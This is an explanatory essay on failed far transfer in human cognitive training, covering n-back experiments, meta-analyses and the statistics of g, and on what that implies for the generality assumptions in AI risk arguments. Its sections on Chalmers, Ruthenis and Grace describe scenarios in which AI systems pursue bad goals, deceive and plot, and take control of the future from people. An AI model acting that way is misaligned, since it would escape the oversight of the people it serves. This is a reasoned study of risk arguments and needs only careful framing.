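# What Failed Far Transfer in Human Cognitive Training Implies About Generality in AI Risk Arguments

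## What is far transfer, and what does it have to do with AI risk?

Transfer of learning is the effect that learning one thing has on a person's ability to do another. Psychologists have studied it for more than a century, largely because schools depend on pupils using what they learn outside the classroom. Near transfer is improvement on tasks that closely resemble the one practised, and far transfer, which psychologists have found much less of, is improvement on tasks that share little with it. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) risk because some arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous describe a machine whose intelligence increases as a whole, affecting nearly everything it does. If people can't raise their intelligence as a whole by training, a sceptic may ask why anyone should expect a machine to do so.

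*Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* (Thompson, Waskom and colleagues, 2013) describes a typical experiment, in which 20 young adults were paid to practise a memory game called the dual n-back for about 40 minutes a day, five days a week, for four weeks. Every three seconds, a square appears somewhere on a screen while a voice reads out a letter. The player presses a key if the square's position or the letter matches the one from n turns earlier, and n rises as the player improves. The average n rose from 3.19 over the first three days to 5.1 over the last three, and all 20 players got substantially better. Before and after the training, they also took a version of Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people pick the missing piece of a visual pattern. Their average score was 13.3 out of 17 before and 13.2 after.

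An influential earlier experiment had reported that the same game raised reasoning scores, but its comparison group had done nothing in the meantime, so motivation or the experience of training might have explained the gain. Thompson and colleagues added an active control group of 19 people who spent the same four weeks learning to track moving dots, and their reasoning scores didn't rise either. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. But Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, pooled many such experiments on children and also found almost no far transfer when the comparison group had something engaging to do.

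### How far is far?

Near transfer is common in everyday life. Sala and Gobet's examples include moving from a Samsung phone to an iPhone, and from cooking spaghetti Bolognese to cooking chicken pasta. Their example of two distant subjects is Latin and mathematics. Around 1900, many educators believed that hard subjects such as Latin strengthened the mind in general, a doctrine known as formal discipline. The psychologist Edward Thorndike tested this doctrine and came to doubt it. According to the National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000), he proposed instead that learning carries over to a new task to the extent that the two tasks share elements, meaning specific facts and skills.

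It can be hard to tell from outside what two tasks have in common. *Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) describes a student, S.F., who practised repeating back strings of random digits read out at one per second. S.F. began with an ordinary span of 7 digits and reached 70 after 18 months. (Ericsson later gave the final figure as 82, in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*.) S.F. was a keen runner and had learned to hear the digits as race times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Three months into the practice, Chase and Ericsson swapped the digits for letters. Remembering letters looks like almost the same task, but S.F.'s span fell back to about six consonants, because race times were no help with letters.

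So distance is a matter of degree, and tasks can be distant in several ways at once. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, set out nine dimensions. Three concern what a person has learned: whether it is a fixed procedure or a broader principle, whether the test measures gains in speed, gains in accuracy or a change of approach, and whether the person must notice unprompted that what they learned applies. The other six are features of the setting, namely the subject matter, the place, the time elapsed, the purpose (such as schoolwork or play), whether the person works alone or with others, and the format (such as writing or speech). The reasoning test that Thompson and colleagues gave was distant from the memory game in subject matter but close in time, since people took it an average of 4.3 days after their last session. It was also close in purpose, since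 both were laboratory exercises done for pay.

Barnett and Ceci conclude that it is a mistake to look for a single number for the size of far transfer. They find substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but note that nobody has tested many of the most important ones. The National Research Council describes an old experiment that shows how much the dimensions can matter. Two groups of children practised throwing darts at a target 12 inches under water, and did equally well. One group had also heard an explanation of how water bends light. When the experimenters moved the target to a depth of 4 inches, that group did much better because it could use the principle to adjust its throws. There are also hints that longer teaching produces broader gains. In an informal review of the literature, the blogger niplav (2024) reports improvements of about 0.3 standard deviations on tests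 of general ability after courses in reasoning and decision-making that lasted a semester or a year, though most of the studies are old and niplav wants to look at them more closely before trusting them. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. About two thirds of people usually fall within one standard deviation of the average.) The claim that far transfer never happens is therefore too strong. It is much easier to defend the claim that a few weeks of practice on one narrow task does little for unrelated tasks.

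### From human training to AI risk

The sceptical argument about AI can be put in four steps:

1. Training in a narrow skill does not raise people's general ability.
2. So there is no single general ability that training can raise.
3. Arguments for AI risk assume that there is one, and that an AI system could gain more and more of it.
4. So those arguments fail.

The first claim supports the second less than it seems to. Playing basketball doesn't make adults taller, but that doesn't mean height is unreal or that nothing can increase it, as better food in childhood can. Likewise, when a mental exercise fails to improve general ability, that is evidence about the exercise, not about whether the ability exists or can be increased in other ways. Thompson and colleagues began from the view that people have something like a general reasoning ability and that it is largely fixed by the end of childhood.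 They cite a study that followed people from age 11 to age 77 and found a correlation of 0.73 between their early and late IQ scores. That view predicts that memory training will fail, so the failure is hardly evidence against it.

The argument has a second gap in its step from people to machines, since engineers can change an AI system in ways that no four-week course changes a brain. A third gap is in its claim about what the risk arguments assume, which may be true of some and false of others. But much of the argument's appeal comes from the word "general", which has at least three meanings here.

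### Three meanings of "general"

The simplest meaning of "general" is breadth, the range of different tasks that a person or system can do well. An individual can have breadth regardless of how others perform, just as a Swiss army knife has many uses whether or not other tools exist. "General" can also describe a correlation between abilities across individuals, where those who do better than others at one thing tend to do better at other things too. This correlation is a property of a population, not of any one person. Finally, "general" can describe the spread of improvement, where getting better at one thing makes the same individual better at others. Far transfer is the spread of improvement to tasks very different from the one practiced.

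Each of these can be true without the other two. Imagine three groups of four people who take an arithmetic test and a drawing test, both marked out of 100 with a pass mark of 60. Within each group, everyone has had the same amount of practice. Each person then practises arithmetic until their score rises by 10 points, and retakes the drawing test.

| Group | Scores before practice (arithmetic, drawing) | Change in drawing after practising arithmetic | What holds |
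|---|---|---|---|
| A | (80, 80), (80, 90), (90, 80), (90, 90) | 0 | Breadth only |
| B | (10, 10), (20, 20), (30, 30), (40, 40) | 0 | Correlation only |
| C | (10, 10), (10, 20), (20, 10), (20, 20) | +10 | Spread only |

Everyone in group A passes both tests, but their arithmetic scores don't predict their drawing scores. In group B, arithmetic scores predict drawing scores perfectly, but nobody can do either subject. In group C, the scores are low and uncorrelated, but practice in one subject improves performance in the other. In real cases, these properties can affect one another. For example, if some members of group C had practised much more than others, they would do better in both subjects, and the scores would be correlated.

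Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) make a similar distinction about AI in *On the Measure of a Model*. They separate generality, defined as average performance across a range of tasks, from what they call realism, the belief that one underlying property called intelligence produces that performance. Their example is a robot that has to play handball, badminton and polo. An engineer can aim for a good average across the three sports, and measure it, without assuming that the robot has some quantity of "athletic intelligence".

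Breadth is harder to measure than the table suggests. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) compare two imaginary agents that both average 0.625 over six tasks. The first scores something on every task and the second fails two outright, so the first seems broader. They then sort the individual questions by difficulty and subject. The second agent answers the easy questions consistently well and does much worse on harder ones, while the first gets every question in one of the four subjects wrong, including the easy ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that an agent is fully general if it can do all tasks up to the same level of difficulty, however low that level is. By this definition, an assistant that can handle only simple requests would be fully general if it handled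 all of them.

### Correlation and the common factor

The meaning that has caused the most confusion is the one about correlation, and it takes a little statistics to see why.

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores go together. To compute it for two tests, we express each person's scores as the number of standard deviations above or below average, multiply each person's two numbers together, and average the products. If people who are above average on one test are mostly above average on the other, most of the products are positive and so is the correlation. At 0 there is no straight-line relation between the scores, and at 1 either score exactly determines the other. At 0.5, people who score one standard deviation above average on one test will score about half a standard deviation above average on the other, with many exceptions.

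When people take a varied set of mental tests, nearly all the correlations come out positive. This finding is called the positive manifold, and the psychologist Charles Spearman described it early in the twentieth century. It shows up in the data that Thompson and colleagues collected before any training began. Across 58 people, scores on the memory game correlated positively with all thirteen of the other mental measures, from 0.16 for reading speed to 0.50 for the Raven's reasoning test. (Six of the thirteen correlations were too weak to rule out chance in a sample that small.)

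Because the scores are correlated, a single number can summarise much of the information in them. Statisticians call this number a common factor, and they call the common factor in human mental test scores g. Researchers often estimate g with the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between people.

For example, suppose there are ten tests and every pair correlates at 0.5. If the scores are scaled so that each test has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, the total variance is 10. Because the tests all correlate equally, the weighted sum with the largest variance gives them equal weight. By convention the squares of the weights must add up to 1, so each weight is 1/√10. The variance of the sum is then one tenth of the total of all the entries in the correlation table, which has ten entries of 1 (each test with itself)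 and ninety of 0.5 (each test with every other test). That gives (10 + 45)/10 = 5.5, or 55% of the total variance. If the tests were uncorrelated, the share would be only 10%, the same as for a single test.

The calculation assumes nothing about minds or about why the scores correlate. In the polemical essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi correctly shows that a dominant common factor has to appear whenever a set of measurements all correlate positively. Shalizi generated a thousand random tables of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, and on average one factor accounted for 47% of the variance. But g can still be useful as a summary. The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* points out that the g from one varied set of tests correlates highly with the g from another, and that g tends to predict life outcomes better than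 other parts of the scores do. The same review calls the cause of the correlations a mystery, and whether g is itself a cause remains in dispute.

The common factor also describes differences between individuals, which doesn't show how a change would affect any one of them. An analysis of ten attributes of different car models in Shalizi's essay illustrates this. The first component is roughly size. Price, engine size, weight and number of seats go up with it, while fuel economy goes down. On this component, cars with bigger engines tend to have more seats, but fitting a bigger engine into a small car doesn't add a seat.

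People may be more like the cars than one would guess. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) had 101 adults do nine mental tasks on about 100 separate days to compare differences between people with each person's day-to-day changes. On a scale where 3 means that all nine tasks contribute equally to the first component, differences between people scored 2.93, while day-to-day changes within a person scored 1.06 after the researchers removed slow trends such as improvement with practice. For almost every task, correlations based on differences between people predicted a person's daily ups and downs no better than guessing that person's average.

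With the slow trends left in, the figure for changes within a person was 2.08, so improvement over the months was more general than the daily fluctuations. But everyone was practising all nine tasks, so their scores would rise together even if practice on each task improved only that task. To find out whether improvement spreads, researchers have to train people on one task and test them on the rest.

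## Which AI risk arguments assume a single general ability?

Many later arguments about AI risk build on *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Chalmers (2010) explains in *The Singularity* that if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it could therefore design a machine better than itself. If each successor does the same, AI ability rises rapidly, which Good called an intelligence explosion.

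Good's definition requires only that a machine beat people at every item on a long list, so a machine with a separate program for each item would qualify, and intelligence need not be a single quantity. Good also knew that ability can be uneven. In a remark quoted on the website organism.earth, in *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he gives machines the advantage in routine calculation and people the advantage in imagination. He introduces a single quantity with the word "better". A machine that is better at designing machines might be no better at medicine or diplomacy, so people will fall further behind in everything only if gains in design bring gains in all other abilities. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accordingly reads Good as assuming that there is an unambiguous concept of general intelligence and that it applies to machines.

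Chalmers begins with a version of the argument that openly assumes a single general ability, giving every system a value for intelligence. "AI+" is AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is AI at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A ranking of systems is not enough to define "proportionate". Intelligence that doubles with each generation on one scale rises by only a fixed amount on a logarithmic scale, and Chalmers grants that a change of scale can make the argument fail. So this version needs both a single quantity and a scale for it that fits people's intuitive sense of how intelligent things are.

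### What the definitions commit people to

Later writers have defined intelligence more carefully. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition is compatible with one ability behind all of that performance or with a thousand unrelated ones. Bostrom's mathematical model of an intelligence explosion, however, treats intelligence as a single number that grows. According to Thorstad, that number doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times its starting value within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

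Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), define intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation, which means steering events towards the outcomes an agent prefers, in many kinds of situation, without using too many resources. The definition concerns what an agent achieves and not how, so an agent with a separate method for each domain could meet it, provided that the methods did not use too many resources. However, saying that one agent has more intelligence than another requires some way of adding up achievements in different domains.

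Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave a formula for doing that in 2007. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and measure it as

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment (a task or situation that gives out rewards), V(π, μ) is the reward that the agent can expect there, and w(μ) is a weight. The sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate. Simpler environments count for more. The weight is 2 to the power of −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.

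Suppose there are just three environments, with K equal to 1, 2 and 2, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. An agent that scores 1 in the simplest environment and 0 in the others has an Υ of 1/2. So does an agent that scores 0 in the simplest environment and 1 in both of the others. By this definition the two are equally intelligent, even though neither can do anything that the other can. Υ is therefore a summary score, like an average mark at school, and a high Υ doesn't require any one underlying ability.

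Some researchers object even to the summary. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, contrast realists, who hold that intelligence is a single universal capacity, with pluralists, who hold that it is many capacities with no common measure. They point out that the weights in the formula make sense only if one can meaningfully compare and combine performance in different environments, which a pluralist may deny. Desert ants find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled, which works very well in a featureless desert but would fail badly in a forest. For a pluralist, it makes little sense to add an ant's desert score to its forest score and call the total its intelligence. A pluralist can still ask whether a particular system could do something dangerous, and whether an intelligence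 explosion could happen.

### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers shows how to state the explosion argument without mentioning intelligence, using two cognitive capacities, G and H. A cognitive capacity is any specific ability on which systems can be compared. G is self-amplifying, which means that increases in G go along with proportionate or greater increases in the ability to build systems that have G. (It is unrelated to g, the common factor in human test scores.) H is a capacity that people care about, such as the ability to do science, create weapons or take over the world. In one of Chalmers's examples, G is programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability. If people can build systems that program better than they do, and this reasoning ability increases with programming ability, then an explosion in programming ability would bring an explosion in the reasoning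 ability.

Chalmers gives two precise senses in which H "goes up with" G. G strictly tracks H if, for any systems a and b with G(a) > G(b), H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b), so a system with twice the G of another must have at least twice the H. G loosely tracks H if, for every level y of H, however high, there is a level x of G such that all systems with G above x have H above y.

The following table shows two ways in which H might depend on G.

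| G | H = 1 + log₂(G) | H = 2 − 1/G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 32 | 6 | 1.97 |
| 1,024 | 11 | 1.999 |

In the middle column, every doubling of G adds 1 to H. G loosely tracks H here, because H has no ceiling. To guarantee an H above 20, for instance, G has to pass 2¹⁹, or 524,288. But G doesn't strictly track H, since going from 2 to 4 doubles G and increases H by only half. In the right-hand column, H rises whenever G does but never reaches 2, so no amount of G guarantees an H of 2 and even loose tracking fails. (Chalmers also describes loose tracking informally, as the condition that a large enough increase in G can always produce some small increase in H. The right-hand column could fit that description, but the formal definition rules out a ceiling.)

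Some real abilities have ceilings. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), a list of gaps in the usual argument for existential risk from AI, gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where a machine can't win more often than the best humans. It may also be impossible for any machine to predict the weather much further ahead than people can. But a ceiling is reassuring only if it is below the level at which the ability becomes dangerous. If H in the right-hand column became dangerous at 1.9, any system with G above 10 would be dangerous.

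To complete the argument, Chalmers defines G′ as the highest value of G that a system is able to build into another system. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if people can build systems with more G than people have, and if G strictly tracks G′ in the systems downstream from us. A system is downstream if it comes at the end of a chain of builders that starts with people and in which G always increases. The argument is then short:

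1. G is self-amplifying, starting from us.
2. G loosely tracks H in the systems downstream from us.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be systems with G and H far beyond human levels.

A defeater is anything that stops systems from using their capacity to build other systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build them.

For example, suppose people have a G of 1 and can build a system with a G of 2. The new system has twice people's G, so by strict tracking it can build a system with at least twice the G of what people can build, or 4. Its successor can build 8, and the tenth system has a G of 1,024. If H follows the middle column of the table, it reaches 11 by the tenth system. H rises by the same amount at every step while G doubles, although Chalmers writes that "H will explode with it". Loose tracking ensures that H will eventually pass any given level, but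 H won't necessarily do so suddenly unless the generations also get shorter.

Chalmers adds that the premises can be weaker. Growth in G doesn't have to continue forever, since seven doublings will do if a hundredfold increase is enough. G also needs to track other capacities in only one type of system, as long as systems of that type can keep building more of the same type.

The premise that G is self-amplifying is still a strong one. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers repeats a parody from a teacher in the audience at a talk. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teachers also teach teachers, so a superteacher could produce even better ones, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers suggests that the parody may fail because it's unclear that we can train a superteacher, and because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce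 pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The capacity of the human brain may also set limits. These doubts concern whether teaching ability amplifies itself, and they would remain even if every good teacher were good at everything else.

### Correlation obstacles

Even a capacity that amplifies itself might not improve other abilities much, a possibility Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle. Programming ability, for example, might explode without any increase in the ability to solve scientific or social problems, or to wage war or make peace. Correlations found in people may also be absent in AI systems, and Chalmers regards how much correlation to expect as an open question. Tracking is more demanding than the correlations between human test scores, because it allows no exceptions, while a correlation of 0.5 allows many. So even a positive manifold among AI abilities wouldn't be enough to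 establish the second premise.

Chalmers replies that G need only track H′, the capacity to build systems that have H, rather than H itself. Chalmers gives happiness as an example of H. Better designers are probably not much happier than other people, but they may well be better at creating happy systems. Similarly, the engineers who built AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could not have beaten Lee themselves.

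Far transfer in human training happens within one individual, but Chalmers's premises compare builders with the systems they build. They don't require any single system to get better at H by getting better at G. So a memory exercise that fails to improve reasoning is not a counterexample to either premise.

But the reply also adds requirements. A brilliant programmer would have to want to build an expert biologist, and might need the results of experiments that nobody has done. Chalmers suspects, without much argument, that enough capacities will correlate to make any intelligence explosion an interesting one. He thinks a lack of motivation is the obstacle most likely to prevent an explosion.

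### Growth is a separate question

One can accept that intelligence is a single quantity and still doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful concept and that AI may come close to human levels of it, but disputes the assumption that growth will keep accelerating until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Ordinary exponential growth may be too slow to produce an explosion. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and still takes twenty years if intelligence doubles every two years.

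Rapid growth also tends to stop. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from the period implied that it would become infinite by 2026. By 2019, the United Nations was projecting that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad argues that research tends to slow down too, because people find the easiest ideas first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at a steady exponential rate between 1971 and 2014, but only because research spending rose enough to offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity.

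The chip example can support either side. Research became much less productive, but growth continued because the amount of research increased so much. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would supply the extra research themselves, and people disagree about whether they could supply it fast enough. Chalmers illustrates what happens if they can't. If a 10% gain in one generation leads to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, the compounded gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers thinks it more likely that small differences between designers lead to large differences in what they design, as with Alan Turing, who helped to bring about the computer, and an average person. In the later reply, Chalmers says that the whole argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and is mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on it.

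Thorstad's objection still applies if we replace intelligence with programming ability, because ideas for writing better programs may also become harder to find. Evidence that human abilities are separate has no direct bearing on how fast any one of them could grow in a machine.

### Is general intelligence all or nothing?

Some people who worry about AI think of general intelligence as a property that a mind either has or lacks. Thane Ruthenis defends this view in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 essay about why it may be hard to give advanced AI systems the right goals. Its main analogy is with Turing-completeness in computer science. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, but a system that falls just short can't do so even with more memory.

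Ruthenis argues that human thought has passed a threshold of this kind. People can form a concept of any mathematical object. They can bundle complicated things into simpler ones, as when they think of a mass of traders as a market, and they can use pen and paper when their memory runs out. If mathematics can describe everything in the universe, people can in principle understand all of it.

This idea differs from g. In Ruthenis's account, all minds past the threshold are equally general. They differ in how much processing power their general reasoning gets, how often they use it, how easily instinct overrides it and how skilled they are at directing it. People are all past the threshold, and differences in g between them are differences of this sort. Other writers on AI risk make a related point by comparing people with chimpanzees instead of with one another. Someone who wants to build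 the first flying machine should ask how birds stay in the air, not why some pigeons fly faster than others.

The threshold view implies that an AI system cannot have some important abilities without the others. According to Ruthenis, a system that can engineer nanotechnology but cannot deceive and plot is no more possible than one that can drive red cars but not blue ones. The view also implies that people may get only one chance to make such a system safe. A system that had only just crossed the threshold would still rely mostly on its older, specialised methods, so researchers who experimented on it would mainly learn about those methods. By the time it relied mostly on general reasoning, it might already be too capable to control.

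Critics point out that even some very simple systems are Turing-complete, and nothing dramatic happens when a system becomes so. If general intelligence is similar, AI may have crossed the threshold long ago, and researchers can keep learning from the systems they have. Defenders answer that general reasoning also needs a large stock of concepts, which is why simple programs don't have it. But engineers have repeatedly succeeded without any obvious general core in areas that once seemed to need one, including strategy games, language and art.

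A sharp threshold can also come at the end of a gradual climb. One critic gives the example of the geometric series a + ar + ar² + ar³ + … Its sum is 2a when r is 0.5, 5a when r is 0.8, and 10a when r is 0.9, and it becomes infinite when r reaches 1. If AI progress looked like this, people would have increasingly capable systems to study before the threshold and would get a good deal of warning.

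The view is also hard to test, because Ruthenis holds that one can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system is weakly general or merely very capable. It does lead to one bold prediction, that systems without general intelligence will be useless for real intellectual progress. Any AI system that makes original discoveries while staying under human control therefore counts against the view as a whole. Either the system can do this work without general intelligence, or AI has crossed the threshold to general intelligence and people can still learn by trial and error.

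### Sorting the arguments

Many arguments for AI risk involve neither an explosion nor a threshold. Grace, who considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but not an overwhelmingly likely outcome, sets out the basic case in three steps:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, meaning systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, those systems are likely to pursue goals.
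2. The outcomes they want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
3. Such systems would be able to take control of the future from people, either rapidly or by gradually gaining power and resources.

Generality matters most in the third step. To gain power gradually, an AI system would probably have to be good at several things, such as making money, persuading people and planning far ahead. Grace also doubts that individual intelligence is what makes people powerful. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person in modern America can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. So someone who believes in a single general ability still has to show that more of it leads to power. Grace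 guesses that AI systems would be very good at absorbing other people's knowledge and at coordinating, but that people might deny them the rights, money and trust they would need.

The arguments in this section fall into three groups according to what they assume about ability.

| What the argument needs | Examples |
|---|---|
| One quantity of intelligence | Good's explosion, as Thorstad reads it; the version with AI+ and AI++ in Chalmers; Bostrom's growth model |
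| Several abilities that rise together | The argument from G and H in Chalmers; the package of abilities in Ruthenis; gradual takeover in Grace |
| One dangerous ability | An AI system that helps someone to make a biological weapon or attack computer networks |

Arguments that require intelligence to be a single quantity are the most vulnerable to doubts about general ability. They are also the easiest to give up, because G and H support much the same conclusion with weaker assumptions.

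The arguments that depend on several abilities rising together differ in how closely those abilities must be linked. Ruthenis's argument requires them to be so closely linked that nobody can separate the useful abilities from the dangerous ones. A gradual takeover only requires a system, or a group of systems, to become good enough at each relevant ability. These abilities could improve for unrelated reasons, for instance because companies train their systems on all of them. The weakest relevant ability may matter more than the average, so uneven ability could affect the risk of such a takeover.

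An argument from one dangerous ability doesn't require generality. An AI system that can design a deadly pathogen can be dangerous even if it is bad at persuasion and long-term planning, because a human user can supply the motive and do the rest. Grace mentions a version without a human user, in which minds only slightly beyond our own could find highly destructive ideas, though such a system would still have to act on them.

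Pluralists can take such dangers seriously. Oldenburg and colleagues note that someone who finds the word "intelligence" uninformative may prefer to ask about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents. They associate realists with fears of superintelligence and pluralists with more immediate harms, such as misinformation and biased software in criminal justice, but acknowledge that many researchers worry about both. A pluralist can deny that general intelligence exists and still believe that programming ability will amplify itself, or that one narrow ability is enough to kill a great many people.

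## What happens when people train one skill?

Thorndike's idea that learning carries over through shared elements, known as the common-elements theory, dates to his 1901 work with the psychologist Robert Woodworth. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues explain in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019) that the elements may be concepts or things people see and hear. Analytic geometry, for example, makes calculus easier because the two subjects overlap.

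The theory fits the pattern that near transfer is common and far transfer is rare, but it is easier to apply after an experiment than before one. It took an experiment to show that S.F.'s method for remembering digits was useless for letters. A theorist who chooses the elements afterwards can explain almost any result.

Douglas Detterman was more pessimistic still. He argued in 1993 that significant transfer hardly ever happens, and that anyone who wants people to learn a skill should teach them that skill directly. Sala and colleagues argue that some people can excel in several fields without transfer, because people of high ability learn each new field faster than others do.

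Supporters of cognitive training hope that demanding tasks share an important element. Their favourite candidate is working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People need it to follow a long sentence, carry a digit in mental arithmetic and keep track of the rules in a visual puzzle, and those with more of it tend to do better on reasoning tests. If working memory contributes to all these skills and practice can increase it, then a memory game should improve them all.

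### Memory games and reasoning

The best-known evidence for this is a 2008 experiment by Jaeggi and colleagues. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, four groups played the dual n-back for about 25 minutes a day, over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, while comparison groups did no training. Most participants took tests of memory and of reasoning with visual patterns before and after. The trained groups' scores rose more than the comparison groups' scores. Training accounted for 17% of the variation in memory for digits and 7% of the variation in reasoning scores. Jaeggi and colleagues concluded that people can raise their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, without practising the tests that measure it.

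Other teams had trouble reproducing this. Redick and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who practised the dual n-back gained no more in intelligence than people who practised searching for objects on a screen. Thompson and colleagues compared people who practised the dual n-back, people who practised tracking dots, and people who did no training. Neither trained group improved more than the untrained group on any test they hadn't practised, including other tests of working memory, although the n-back group kept their skill at the game for at least six months. In *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, Clark, Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (2017) gave people six weeks of online training and compared them with people who trained their processing speed and people who did nothing. Their results also favoured the conclusion that the training has no wider effect. Guye and von Bastian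 (2017) gave 25 sessions of memory training to adults aged 65 to 80, in a trial with 142 participants, and did not find even near transfer to other memory tasks.

A few weeks of training may be too short. In *Training Working Memory for Two Years*, Watrin and colleagues paid people to do 40 hours of memory training over two years. Working memory scores improved substantially. On separate tests of fluid intelligence, the difference between the trained and untrained groups ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 standard deviations, and on a combined measure it was 0.08. The reported p-value for the combined measure is 0.52, which implies a margin of error of about ±0.24. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit, but a true gain of 0.3 would fall just within that margin. In *Working memory training won't make you more intelligent*, Young points out that the only intervention known to raise intelligence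 reliably is education, which takes several hours a day for years.

### Why small experiments mislead

Sala and colleagues found that the typical cognitive training experiment has about 20 people in each group, far too few to measure a modest benefit. Suppose test scores are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and each of two groups has n people. Even if the training does nothing, the groups' average gains will differ by chance, and the standard deviation of that difference is about √(2/n), which is 0.32 for groups of 20. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard deviation, which here means at least 0.62.

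Now suppose the training has a real benefit of 0.3 standard deviations, which would be valuable. An experiment of this size can detect it only if luck at least doubles the apparent benefit, which will happen about 15% of the time. The other 85% of the time, the training will appear not to work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.3, researchers need about 175 people in each group, and Sala and colleagues found hardly any trials that large.

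Individual failures in small experiments are therefore less convincing than they look. Successes are unreliable too, because a result from a group of 20 is significant only if the estimated effect is 0.62 or more, however small the true effect is. Journals prefer to publish significant results, so the published literature contains a disproportionate number of these lucky overestimates, a distortion called publication bias.

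### Pooling the evidence

A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Sala and colleagues combined several meta-analyses into a second-order meta-analysis, which covered 332 samples and 21,968 people. They wanted to find out how large the average benefit of training is and whether it depends on the kind of person or the kind of training.

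Memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by an average of 0.45 standard deviations for typically developing children, 0.55 for children with learning disabilities, 0.20 for adults and 0.29 for older adults. Sala and colleagues calculated that chance, which affects each average because it comes from a limited number of people, explained only about a quarter of the spread between them, so the groups probably do differ. For far transfer, the four averages were 0.13, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.13. They differ by less than one would expect from chance alone, so there is no sign that any group benefits more than another.

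Sala and colleagues ran this analysis on three sets of samples. Two cover memory training, one with 99 samples for near transfer and the other with 119 for far transfer. The third, with 233 samples, adds far transfer from video games, music lessons, chess lessons and "exergames", which combine mental and physical exercise. They calculated the average gain for each set in four ways.

| Average gain, in standard deviations | Near transfer, memory training | Far transfer, memory training | Far transfer, all programmes |
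|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| After correcting for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only, after correcting for publication bias | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Near transfer remains after every correction, while far transfer disappears. Sala and colleagues conclude that the absence of far transfer is "an invariant of human cognition".

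Confidence in the bottom row depends on the corrections for publication bias, which involve a good deal of judgement. In one method, researchers plot each study's result against its standard error, a measure of imprecision, and fit a line. If small, imprecise studies report larger benefits, the line slopes, and researchers can follow it down to the result they would expect from a perfectly precise study. But that end of the line is often far from most of the data. For memory training in adults, the average far transfer in studies with active control groups was 0.09. The corrected figure was −0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.18 either way, so the correction could easily be too large or too small.

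Another method adds imaginary studies to balance the unusually favourable ones. The methods often disagree, and when there was no clear evidence of a benefit, Sala and colleagues generally chose the estimate closest to zero. They had assumed that training cannot do harm, so a strongly negative estimate looked like a mistake. For action video games, they used an estimate of −0.01 instead of −0.43. Choosing estimates near zero also tends to produce averages that are near zero and close to one another. This choice, which they acknowledge is partly arbitrary, contributed to the perfect agreement in the bottom row.

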